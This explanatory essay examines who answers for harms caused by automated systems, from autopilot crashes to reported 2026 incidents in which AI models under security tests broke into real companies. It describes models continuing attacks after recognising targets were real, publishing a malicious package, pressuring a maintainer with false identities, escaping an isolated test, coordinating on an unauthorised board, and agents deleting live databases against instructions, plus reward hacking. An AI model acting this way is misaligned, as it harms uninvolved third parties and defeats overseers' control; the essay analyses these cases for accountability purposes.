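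Flight 006 fits this description quite well. The NTSB listed failings of the captain as both the probable cause and the contributing factor, although it thought the autopilot had hidden the problem from him. Someone reading the transcript of such a flight can more easily imagine the pilot looking at the right instrument than imagine engineers, years earlier, choosing a different way for the autopilot to signal that it was near its limit.

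Flight 4184 fits this pattern less well. The BEA's account focused on the crew, but the NTSB defended them at length and in 1996 blamed the manufacturer and the regulators. Even the revised findings list no pilot error as a cause. The pilots' union took part in the investigation and argued against both petitions, which may have helped. So it is easy to blame the person who takes over when an autopilot reaches its limit, but investigators don't have to.

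A handful of cases chosen to illustrate the moral crumple zone also can't show how often it happens. And calling a case a moral crumple zone assumes that the operator got too much blame, which is usually the point in dispute, as it is when juries judge drivers who relied on driver-assistance systems. Someone who thinks the captain of Flight 006 should have used the rudder, as his training manual told him to, will say that the NTSB blamed the right person.

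### Leveson's systems approach

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as the result of inadequate control across a whole structure, from lawmakers and regulators through manufacturers and airlines to pilots and their equipment. Each level sets limits on the one below and needs feedback about whether those limits are working. A controller with an inaccurate model of what it controls can cause an accident even if no part has broken. Leveson is also wary of blame, because people tend to stop investigating once they have found someone to hold responsible.

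The FAA was in much the same position as the captain of Flight 006. It was supposed to ensure that the ATR remained safe in service, but it had little of the information that ATR had collected about the earlier incidents. The airline's parent company had much more. The French regulator had passed on ATR's analysis of the incident at Mosinee but not those of the later ones, because it believed its agreement with the United States required it to report only mandatory repairs and changes. The NTSB accepted in 2002 that the agreement did not specifically require more, so nobody had broken it.

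One objection to this approach is that it can spread responsibility too thinly. The NTSB's revised findings on Flight 4184 divide five contributing factors among three organisations, and the probable cause names none of the three. If an accident is the fault of a whole system, each organisation can say that its part was small and that the others should have caught the problem.

Leveson's approach gives a partial answer. Each level has its own duties, and analysts should identify which of them it failed to carry out. This is more specific than saying everyone was involved, though it doesn't determine how much blame each level deserves. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that the FAA collect foreign manufacturers' analyses of incidents. The FAA replied that it would have to review thousands of reports and lacked the resources. In 1999 the NTSB formally recorded this response as unacceptable,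 so it is at least clear which organisation had declined to do the work.

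## Who was responsible when AI models under test broke into real companies?

When AI models broke into real companies during security tests in 2026, most of the published detail came from the organisations that had built the models or run the tests. After an air accident, by contrast, a public body examines the flight recorders and publishes its findings. In the largest group of cases, the organisations agree that the models had internet access they should not have had. How much this access explains is less clear, because some of the models carried on after noticing that their targets were real, while others stopped.

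### The tests at Irregular

Irregular is a security firm that tests AI models for their developers before release. It was running *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the evaluator hides secret information, the flag, on a computer and the model has to break in and find it. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company, but it matched a real internet domain, and the test machines were connected to the internet.

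Models from four developers reached real systems during Irregular's tests.

| Developer and date of disclosure | What the models broke into | What they did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Systems of three organisations | One model continued, one decided it was still in a simulation, one stopped |
| OpenAI, 4 August | A real website | OpenAI reports only that the model mistook the site for part of the test |
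| Meta, 5 August | A third-party service | Meta was still investigating |
| Google, 18 September | Systems of three companies | Stopped, according to Google |

The public learned of these breaches over seven weeks, although The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular had told all the developers concerned in late July. Irregular also confirmed that the breaches were all part of the same issue. Its postmortem of 14 August, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traces that issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The postmortem did not state how many incidents there were in total, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticised it for leaving important questions open.

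### What Claude knew about its targets

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found six that led to break-ins. In all six, the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, and did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

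Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the real company that shared a name with Irregular's invented one. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and mistook it for the target. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

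In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, Mythos had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The date was correct, but it presumably seemed to be in the future because the model's training data ended earlier.

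In the sixth break-in, an internal research model searched roughly 9,000 possible targets and got into one company's system, believing that everything it could reach was simulated. Later it noticed that the system belonged to an account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped, but warns against drawing firm conclusions because this was not a controlled comparison. The models also saw different evidence. Opus had found a company with the target's name, which gave it some reason to think the company was meant to be part of the test, while the internal model had found a company with no connection to the test. Anthropic would have to put both models in the same situation to find out whether the newer one is more likely to stop.

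Google's models seem to have behaved much like Anthropic's internal model. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that its Gemini model had mistaken the real sites for part of the test and had stopped in each case before doing further damage. Before it stopped, Gemini had guessed a password and used it to enter a real company's service. Google had not announced the breaches before The Wall Street Journal reported them because it thought its safety checks had worked. Anthropic judged similar behaviour more strictly, saying that its internal model had gone further before stopping than the company would want.

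### Whose fault was it?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the test set-up than in what the model was trying to do. This is a reasonable defence of much of Claude's behaviour. Claude was responding to a false statement about its surroundings, much as a thermostat next to a candle responds correctly to a misleading temperature. Evaluators also deliberately make simulated companies look realistic, so a realistic company was not strong evidence that Claude had left the simulation.

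OpenAI (2026) gives a similar account of its own case. It had told its models they had no internet access, and it attributes the access they did have to a mistake in Irregular's set-up. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Constantin argues that four laboratories losing control of four models would be a story about what models can do, whereas one badly configured test is a story about managing a supplier. But the same faulty test can be evidence about both. The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why Opus continued after recognising one.

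Irregular goes further than its customers and suggests that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. It points out that models went wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's figure is lower, at about 1 run in 23,500. These rates are low partly because few runs led a model to a real company. To judge the models, we need to know how often they continued after finding evidence that a target was real. Opus 4.7 continued in all four such runs, though all four involved the same company and the same misleading name.

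Anthropic still partly faults its models. It says that the lengths Mythos went to in publishing the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever Mythos believed, and that Anthropic will focus more training on this. Mythos had tried to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account, which should have made it doubt that it was still in an exercise. If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system cannot bear moral responsibility, then saying that the model should have stopped is a criticism of the people who trained it.

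The developers had other ways to prevent the break-ins. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests and watched the logs as the tests ran. It thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that customers normally get with its models, to measure what the models could do without them. It says those safeguards would have blocked the break-ins.

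Irregular's duties were more specific. It chose the company name and normally checks that such names don't belong to anybody, but this time it missed the real domain. It also ran the machines with the open connection. Irregular replies that it gave the models the internal addresses of their target, and that they went after the real domain without being told to. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its prompt set no limits, because telling a model where its target is doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere.

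Irregular could also have foreseen that a model might look elsewhere. In earlier experiments with a fictional company, it had found that AI agents doing routine office work sometimes turned to hacking without being asked. A model instructed to hack was at least as likely to try routes that nobody had planned.

According to the postmortem, the real domain also lacked several common security measures. That helps explain why the models got in, but it matters little in dividing blame between the parties to the test. The domain's owner had not agreed to take part and had no reason to expect an attack from an AI laboratory's test.

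Several changes might each have prevented these break-ins, including a sealed network, a clearer prompt, the usual safeguards and a model that stopped sooner. As with the cold and the small heater, each party can therefore say, perhaps correctly, that somebody else could have prevented the harm. But each also failed at part of its own job, and we can see this without dividing the harm into shares. Anthropic comes close to accepting this when it says that many factors contributed but that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Responsibility here means a duty to prevent future harm, which Anthropic can accept without admitting blame or liability.

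US politicians were less willing to accept a faulty set-up as an explanation. In a letter to Meta of 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such "misconfigurations" unacceptable when so much was at stake. It also asked whether Meta had told the model not to break the rules of the test, whether the task was solvable as designed, and whether Meta had restarted the model from earlier points or repeated the test with controlled changes. The answers could help to show how much of the behaviour was due to the model and how much to the test.

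### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test that OpenAI was running itself in an environment it had isolated from the internet. The agents got out by finding and using a previously unknown software flaw, so an open connection does not explain this attack. Anthropic stresses this difference in its own defence, since Claude went through a connection that was already open.

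Here OpenAI was both the developer and the evaluator, so it could not blame a supplier for the test. Such a test measures how good a model is at breaking into computers, so its designers should expect the model to find flaws they have missed. Even if nobody could have protected the environment against an unknown flaw, as OpenAI might argue, designers can still prepare for one, for example by watching for signs that an agent has got out. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that it took about a week to detect the attack.

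The agents also influenced one another. According to METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, they coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and a typical agent joined in after coming across the board. The messages already on the board were part of a late-arriving agent's environment, but they were also the output of OpenAI's own system. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that an agent joined because of what it had read, but the cause would still be inside the system that OpenAI had built and was running.

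This case had more independent scrutiny than most. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises studying what the agents had done. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The study did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing another attack, so the researchers were better placed to explain the agents' behaviour than to judge how well the company had responded to it.

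### Different models in the same test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally came closer to a fair comparison between models. Between 25 and 28 July it ran seven models on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It found 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. AISI gives the number of runs only for the two models that took these actions, but the rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction.

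| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

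The totals of 17 and 2 exaggerate the difference between the models, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent. A better measure is the share of runs in which each model acted without authorisation, which was 21 per cent for Mythos and 3 per cent for Sol. If the two models were equally likely to act without authorisation, and the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

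But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. In Sol's only bad run, OpenAI says, Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. If four of the nine Mythos runs went wrong only because of such leftovers, the remaining difference would be five runs against one, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time.

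The task also varied between runs. In some, a mistake in AISI's prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. If Mythos had more of these runs than Sol, the prompt may explain some of the difference between them. But the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also found it in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

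The programmer Simon Willison drew the opposite lesson from the comparison between models, finding it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets (Willison, 2026). AISI's conditions made the attacks possible, and it had never told the agents to keep their attacks off the open internet, although OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks they could attack and named some systems that were off limits. Yet in 112 of the 122 runs, the agents attacked no real targets under the same conditions. The conditions did not force the behaviour, although some of the other models may have lacked the skill to attempt it.

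AISI accepts part of the blame. It says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. This is harder to excuse because its test began four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that this disclosure and Anthropic's, nine days later, showed that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". OpenAI's disclosure gave AISI a warning that Irregular did not have, because Irregular's tests had gone wrong in the spring, before either disclosure.

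### When the ranking reverses

In September, AISI reported a second comparison, this time in a simulation so that no real systems were at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on a software project outside the permitted targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

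The report doesn't give the number of runs. If Astra and Sol had equal numbers, the percentages imply at least 48 runs each. With 48 each, Astra made 14 attacks and Sol made 3. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1 per cent of the time, so the figures probably reflect a real difference between the models in this simulation. AISI says the main limitation is that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation.

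OpenAI's own test, described earlier, ranked the two models in the opposite order, because Sol often went beyond its authorised target and Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for presenting Astra as far better behaved and omitting the independent findings. The two tests measured different kinds of misbehaviour, and the safeguards may have differed too, so the results could both be correct. If they are, neither model is safer in every respect, and a company choosing between them needs to know which test is closer to its own use.

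AISI also tried a stricter prompt, which allowed attacks only on a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. This weakens any general claim that a clearer prompt would have prevented the earlier break-ins, although Anthropic made that claim about Claude, not Astra.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI's automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. The reply was therefore one cause of the attacks that followed, since a person might have said no. But Astra had been unsure enough to ask, and it went ahead without a clear answer.

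### What the parties changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem, and arranged for METR to review the incidents. At the end of August it was still analysing Irregular's and AISI's tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and when to stop a test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that Meta said it would publish a full account once it had the facts.

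Irregular disabled the scenario that had caused the trouble. It plans to recheck invented names before each set of runs, because somebody can register a matching domain at any time. It also plans to agree with customers in writing on how each test works. It kept at least one of the customers involved and later published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on its tests of OpenAI's next model.

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on who was at fault in the Irregular break-ins. The senator asked Meta to reply by 7 September, but a senator's letter does not decide liability.

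AISI decided that its staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which had previously been the default in tests like this one. It also began introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. In a later test, which AISI reported in December, a misconfigured router let two OpenAI models reach protected parts of a simulated network that they should have had to break into first, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This time AISI had kept internet access off, as Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, so the mistake made the test easier but did not let the models reach anybody outside it.

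## Must the designer answer for whatever the system does?

After the Irregular break-ins, each party could point to something that another party should have done. A stricter rule would end such disputes by making whoever built a system answer for everything it does, in any surroundings. Some people conclude from the argument that this rule is right, but that conclusion needs a premise that the four steps don't include.

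### The case for the strict rule

The missing premise could be that the designer has taken on the job of dealing with the environment. A company that sells a heating system with a thermostat, rather than a plain heater, is selling a warm house whatever the weather, and can charge more because the buyer no longer has to think about the weather. The company takes the credit when the house stays warm through a hard January, so it seems unfair for it to blame the weather on the one night the house goes cold.

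On this view, AI developers have taken on even more responsibility, because they sell models that can deal with requests nobody listed in advance. A developer therefore can't excuse a failure by saying it never expected the request.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) give a further reason in *The accountability vacuum*. They argue that when a system seems to decide something, it is always carrying out goals, limits and permissions that people chose. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a fault in a tool that shows customers their spending. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that nobody could have stopped the agent once it had started, and that Amazon had never extended to agents its rule that two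 people must approve a change.

The strict rule looks right here partly because Amazon both built the agent and ran the system it deleted. The permissions and the approval rule were choices about how to use Kiro, not part of its design. If another company had made those choices, both companies would have been answerable by the same reasoning. Medsker and Virmani say that developers should build agents that need few permissions and be honest about what the agents can't do, while deployers should limit what an agent can reach and make sure somebody can stop it.

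The argument from credit also has a limit. It shows that a company can't claim every success and disown every failure, but a company can avoid that inconsistency by claiming less. ATR, for example, could take credit for safe flights in the icing conditions its aircraft was certified for without promising anything about flights in others. So the argument makes a designer responsible only for what the designer led people to expect, including through advertisements. This may cover a great deal of what the system does, but rarely all of it.

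### From causes to blame

Suppose an AI agent misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's records. In one case, the developer saw the agent make this mistake in testing and released it anyway. In another, the developer tested the agent carefully, found nothing wrong, and told customers to keep backups. In a third, the developer found the mistake and added a block on deletions, but the deployer removed the block to save time.

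The model, the instruction and the deletion are the same in all three versions, so it is equally hard in each to divide the result between the model and the instruction. But the developer is plainly to blame in the first version, probably not in the second, and much less to blame than the deployer in the third. The versions differ in what the developer could foresee, what it could control, and whether it did what it should have done. Step 3 of the argument would not establish any of these, even if it were true without qualification.

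Porter and colleagues treat causing an outcome as necessary but not sufficient for blame. They also separate two things that "answer for" can mean. If an actor is the author of an outcome, it is reasonable to ask for the actor's reasons. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe each other. The careful developer in the second version owes its customers an explanation, and may have a good one. The strict rule is much more plausible as a rule about explanations than about blame. A designer usually knows more than anyone else about why its system acted as it did, so it could reasonably have a duty to investigate every serious failure, even when it isn't to blame.

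Confusing cause with blame can also make accidents harder to understand. Porter and colleagues report that, in its guidance, NHS England tells people who investigate harm to patients not to use the word "cause", because readers strongly associate it with blame.

### Does a learning machine leave a gap?

Some philosophers have the opposite worry, that nobody will meet the conditions for blame when certain machines do harm. Andreas Matthias called this the *responsibility gap* in 2004. He started from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A learning machine can change the rules it acts on while it is running, so its maker can't predict what it will do and isn't responsible for it. The machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, so nobody can be held responsible for the harm.

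One of his examples, which Champagne (2025) discusses in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, is a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually settle on the best behaviour, but can't predict what a lift will do in a given situation.

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, without any targeting error or confusion in its orders. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges. Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the officer who sent the aircraft, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

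People who can't predict what a system will do may still be able to foresee the harm it could cause, which weakens both arguments. The lift manufacturer can't predict where a particular lift will go at noon. But it can foresee that a system rewarded only for short average waits may neglect a floor that few people use, and it can set a maximum wait. A thermostat's maker can't predict how much gas a house will burn on a given night either, because any mechanism that adjusts to its surroundings is unpredictable to someone who doesn't know what those surroundings will be. An officer who sends out an aircraft that may choose any target knows that it may do so and, like someone who fires a gun into fog, may be to blame for sending it at all.

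Matthias's argument works better for new kinds of harm. In Anthropic's experiment on cheating, described earlier, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. The first developer to release a model with this problem might have had a fair excuse, but a developer that did so after Anthropic published its results would not. Some gaps in responsibility therefore close as people learn more, though new ones may open.

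The philosopher Deborah Johnson holds that if there is a gap in responsibility, it will come from human choices and not from the complexity of the technology. People decide whether to release a machine that nobody understands, and they can settle in advance who will answer for it. She also argues that keeping people responsible puts pressure on developers to make their devices safe. But a gap can be real even if people chose to leave it, and someone hurt by a machine gains little from learning that society could have named a responsible party.

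Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but thinks we needn't worry much about them. A manufacturer, programmer or operator who was careless or malicious is to blame, however autonomous the machine. A gap can arise only where everyone took proper care, so people still have a reason to be careful.

Champagne objects that a gap in responsibility is a problem by definition, just as a calamity that bothers nobody would not be a calamity. Königs could reply by giving up the word "gap" and saying that some harms are nobody's fault. Champagne also objects that nobody can take care to limit what a truly autonomous machine does, because its particular acts have no causal link to its makers. But he says nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions in this sense. With today's AI models, a developer can do a lot to limit behaviour that it can't predict in detail. Anthropic,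 for example, greatly reduced the misbehaviour in its experiment by changing the description of the training tasks.

A more serious difficulty for Königs is how many people such harms could affect. Even if every developer is careful, a rare fault in a model with many millions of users may hurt thousands of them. They would have nobody to blame, but they would still need help with their losses.

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "responsibility gap". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it covers several problems, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing it with two more precise concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". These problems also have different remedies. For example, an insurance scheme can compensate someone whom nobody has wronged, but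 it can't give them an explanation of what happened.

### Many hands

Harm may also seem to be nobody's fault because so many people had a part in it. Each person may understand and control their own part, but no part looks large enough to account for the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980. It can arise without a machine that learns, or any machine.

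Suppose a company releases an AI model built by ten teams, each of which accepted a 1 per cent chance that its part would cause a serious failure. If these chances are independent, the model has a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one serious failure, even though every team kept to a limit that sounds strict.

The mistake was that nobody had the job of adding the teams' risks together, and working out how much each team contributed would not reveal it. A manager could have given somebody that job. If all ten teams work for one company, the company can take the blame, since Porter and colleagues hold that institutions can bear moral responsibility as well as legal liability. Blame is harder to assign if the teams are split among the developer, the deployer and an outside evaluator, because there may be no manager above them all.

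Porter and colleagues warn that companies can hide behind the complexity of an AI system. They argue that responsibility for its effects must trace back to people and institutions, unless we allow that responsibility can "simply evaporate". This is a good reason to keep searching when the first few parties deny responsibility. But it doesn't show that every search will find somebody to blame, a claim Matthias and Königs would dispute.

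### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) propose closing the responsibility gap by keeping an autonomous robot switched off until a person has publicly agreed to take the blame for whatever it does. They call this a "blank check". The volunteer doesn't need to have designed the robot or to control its decisions. In their original version, which was about war, the volunteer would be someone of high military or political standing.

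They argue that this is fairer than the alternatives because the person consents before anyone knows the outcome. If other people choose whom to blame, they are either framing someone in advance or finding a scapegoat afterwards. Someone who volunteers afterwards is a martyr and can't have deterred anyone, because the robot would have done the harm without them. Under the proposal, a robot that nobody will vouch for stays switched off.

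Maximilian Kiener, whom Champagne and Tonkens quote, objects that a declaration can't make a faultless person blameworthy. They reply that an indirect fault is enough, since the robot could not have acted if the volunteer had not vouched for it. But if switching on the robot was reckless, the volunteer would have been to blame even without a declaration. If the decision was reasonable, "blame" still seems the wrong word. Champagne and Tonkens compare their volunteer to a parent who vouches for a grown child's mortgage. That parent may have to pay if the child defaults, but nobody thinks the parent has defaulted.

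A promise of this kind can still create a duty to pay. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reports that some makers of self-driving cars have pledged to bear responsibility for any accidents their cars cause. Such a pledge supplies the premise that the strict rule was missing, at least for compensation. Applying the rule to a company that has made no such pledge would require another reason.

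### Putting the cost on the cheapest avoider

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, would stop asking who is responsible for what a robot does, a question he calls a "nonproblem". He argues that all behaviour has physical and social causes, so it is hard to call anyone responsible except in a very weak sense. In his view, people hold somebody responsible because they want better behaviour, and they can get it by providing the right incentives. Making designers pay for harm may therefore help, even when they took every precaution to avoid it. Hooker's example is strict product liability in the United States, which makes manufacturers pay for defects however carefully they designed the product. The price of the product then includes the cost of the harm it does.

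An incentive can work even if it is unjust. Engineers might become very careful if the government threatened to fine their parents. Hooker says incentives must respect people's autonomy, which presumably rules this out. But then he needs to say whom it is acceptable to burden and why, which is a large part of the question he wanted to drop.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a more definite rule in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. The aim is to keep the total cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible.

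Suppose a company rents a coding agent from its developer, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent will destroy £1 million worth of a customer's data. The expected loss is £100,000 a year. The developer could prevent the destruction by spending £60,000 a year on further training, or the company could prevent it by spending £5,000 a year to keep the agent away from live data, but the customer can do nothing to prevent it.

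| Who bears the loss | What that party does | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Nothing | £100,000 |
| Developer | Trains the model further | £60,000 |
| Deployer | Keeps the agent away from live data | £5,000 |

Calabresi's rule places the cost on the deployer. But if 100 companies rent the agent and face the same risk, keeping it away from live data costs £5,000 for each company, or £500,000 in total, while further training still costs £60,000 because it protects them all at once. The developer is then the cheapest avoider, as it would be with more than twelve deployers. The rule now places the cost on the developer, even though the model and its surroundings contribute to each deletion exactly as before.

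Medsker and Virmani describe a 2025 incident in which Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit and told it not to touch his live data. The agent wiped the database anyway, destroying records of more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had taken the precaution that was easiest for him, and it failed. Afterwards Replit began to separate live data from test data automatically, which protects its customers without each having to arrange it.

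The rule becomes less simple when both parties should take precautions. Suppose the developer and the deployer can each spend £10,000 a year on a precaution, with these results:

| Precautions taken | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £100,000 | £0 | £100,000 |
| One | £40,000 | £10,000 | £50,000 |
| Both | £5,000 | £20,000 | £25,000 |

If the developer always pays for the loss, it will take its own precaution, but the deployer will have no financial reason to take one. The total expected cost is then £50,000, twice what it would be if both took precautions. (The developer could offer the deployer a discount for being careful, if it had a way to check.) A better rule would make the deployer pay for the loss if it didn't take its precaution, and the developer pay otherwise. The deployer would then rather spend £10,000 than face an expected loss of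 at least £40,000. If the deployer was careful, the developer would spend £10,000 to reduce its own expected loss from £40,000 to £5,000. But this rule depends on what the deployer ought to have done, so even a rule chosen for its incentives relies on a judgement about duties.

Calabresi's rule can also place the cost on the victim. With better security, the company whose name Irregular had accidentally used might have kept the AI models out at very little expense. If so, it may have been the cheapest avoider of a break-in it had no part in arranging. Most people would still think Irregular and the developers should pay. The rule is a reasonable way to divide costs between companies that both chose to profit from an AI system, but it needs limits when the harm falls on somebody who never agreed to be involved.

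### Those who build or choose the environment

If a developer can't escape responsibility merely by blaming the environment, the same reasoning applies to people who built or chose that environment and try to do so by blaming only the model. Nobody is responsible for the weather, but deployers, evaluators and users create much of an AI model's environment.

The argument for the strict rule can therefore also be made against the deployer. A deployer that chooses a model for a job, and profits when the job goes well, seems to have accepted responsibility for what the model does. This version is about as persuasive as the original. Both the designer and the deployer may be responsible, since holding one responsible does not make the other less so. But if they are arguing over who should pay for the damage, the argument gives no reason to choose one over the other.

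The parties usually know different things. Only the family can see that there is a candle next to their thermostat, but the manufacturer knows how the candle will affect the heating. If the manual explains this, the family should move the candle. If it doesn't, they may not realise the candle is the cause and may blame the boiler. How much the family should answer for depends partly on what the manufacturer told them, just as the case against ATR depended partly on what ATR had told the airlines about freezing rain.

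An AI developer can find out more easily than a deployer that its model handles some kinds of instruction badly, but only the deployer may know that its staff write such instructions every day. A deployer that ignores a clear warning has little excuse, and the same is true of a developer that hides the warning in a long document and then blames the deployer for not reading it.

People can also create an environment to do harm, for example by hiding instructions on a web page to make any AI agent that reads it send them passwords. They are fully to blame for the theft. But a developer that knows such attacks are common should prepare for them, as a maker of ships' cameras should prepare for salt, and is also to blame if it doesn't.

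### Whom do people blame?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people in Britain and the United States judge such cases. Each participant read a story in which somebody hacks a bank's accounts after a person and an AI system interact, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the outcome. Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

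The researchers recruited 50 people for the first study, 159 for the second (although the reported group sizes add up to 162) and 160 for each of the other three. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the average rating for causality, followed by the average rating for blame.

| Study | What happened in the story | Person | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 42 / 45 | 80 / 78 | |
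| 2 | Person tells AI to hack | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | |
| 2 | Person asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | |
| 2 | AI decides to seek money and to hack | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | |
| 3 | AI tells person to hack | 84 / 87 | 56 / 57 | |
| 3 | AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 93 / 94 | 27 / 26 | |
| 4 | Person tells AI to hack, developer had ignored a test result | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
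| 4 | Person asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had tested too little | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| 5 | Person tells AI to hack, story describes AI as two parts | 89 / 93 | Model 52 / 48, tool 57 / 50 | |
| 5 | Person asks for money, AI chooses to hack, story describes AI as two parts | 25 / 28 | Model 69 / 70, tool 78 / 79 | |

In the first two studies, participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen to hack the bank. Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the method made no significant difference. The third study reversed the roles, and people judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same conduct. A person got a blame score of 94 for choosing to hack, and an AI got 74. For ordering the hack, a person got 87 and an AI got 57. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse. Earlier research on whether people blame machines more or less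 than humans had given mixed results.

In the fourth study, participants also rated how much they blamed the developer, and the ratings were high in both stories. In one, the developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and had released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had not tested the AI properly. The ratings were about equal, but this doesn't show that participants thought the two failings equally bad, because the stories also differed in what the user had asked for.

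Adding the developer seems to have shifted blame away from the user but not from the AI. When the user had only asked for money, his blame fell from 50 in the second study to 36 in the fourth, even though participants in the fourth had an extra reason to blame him: he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

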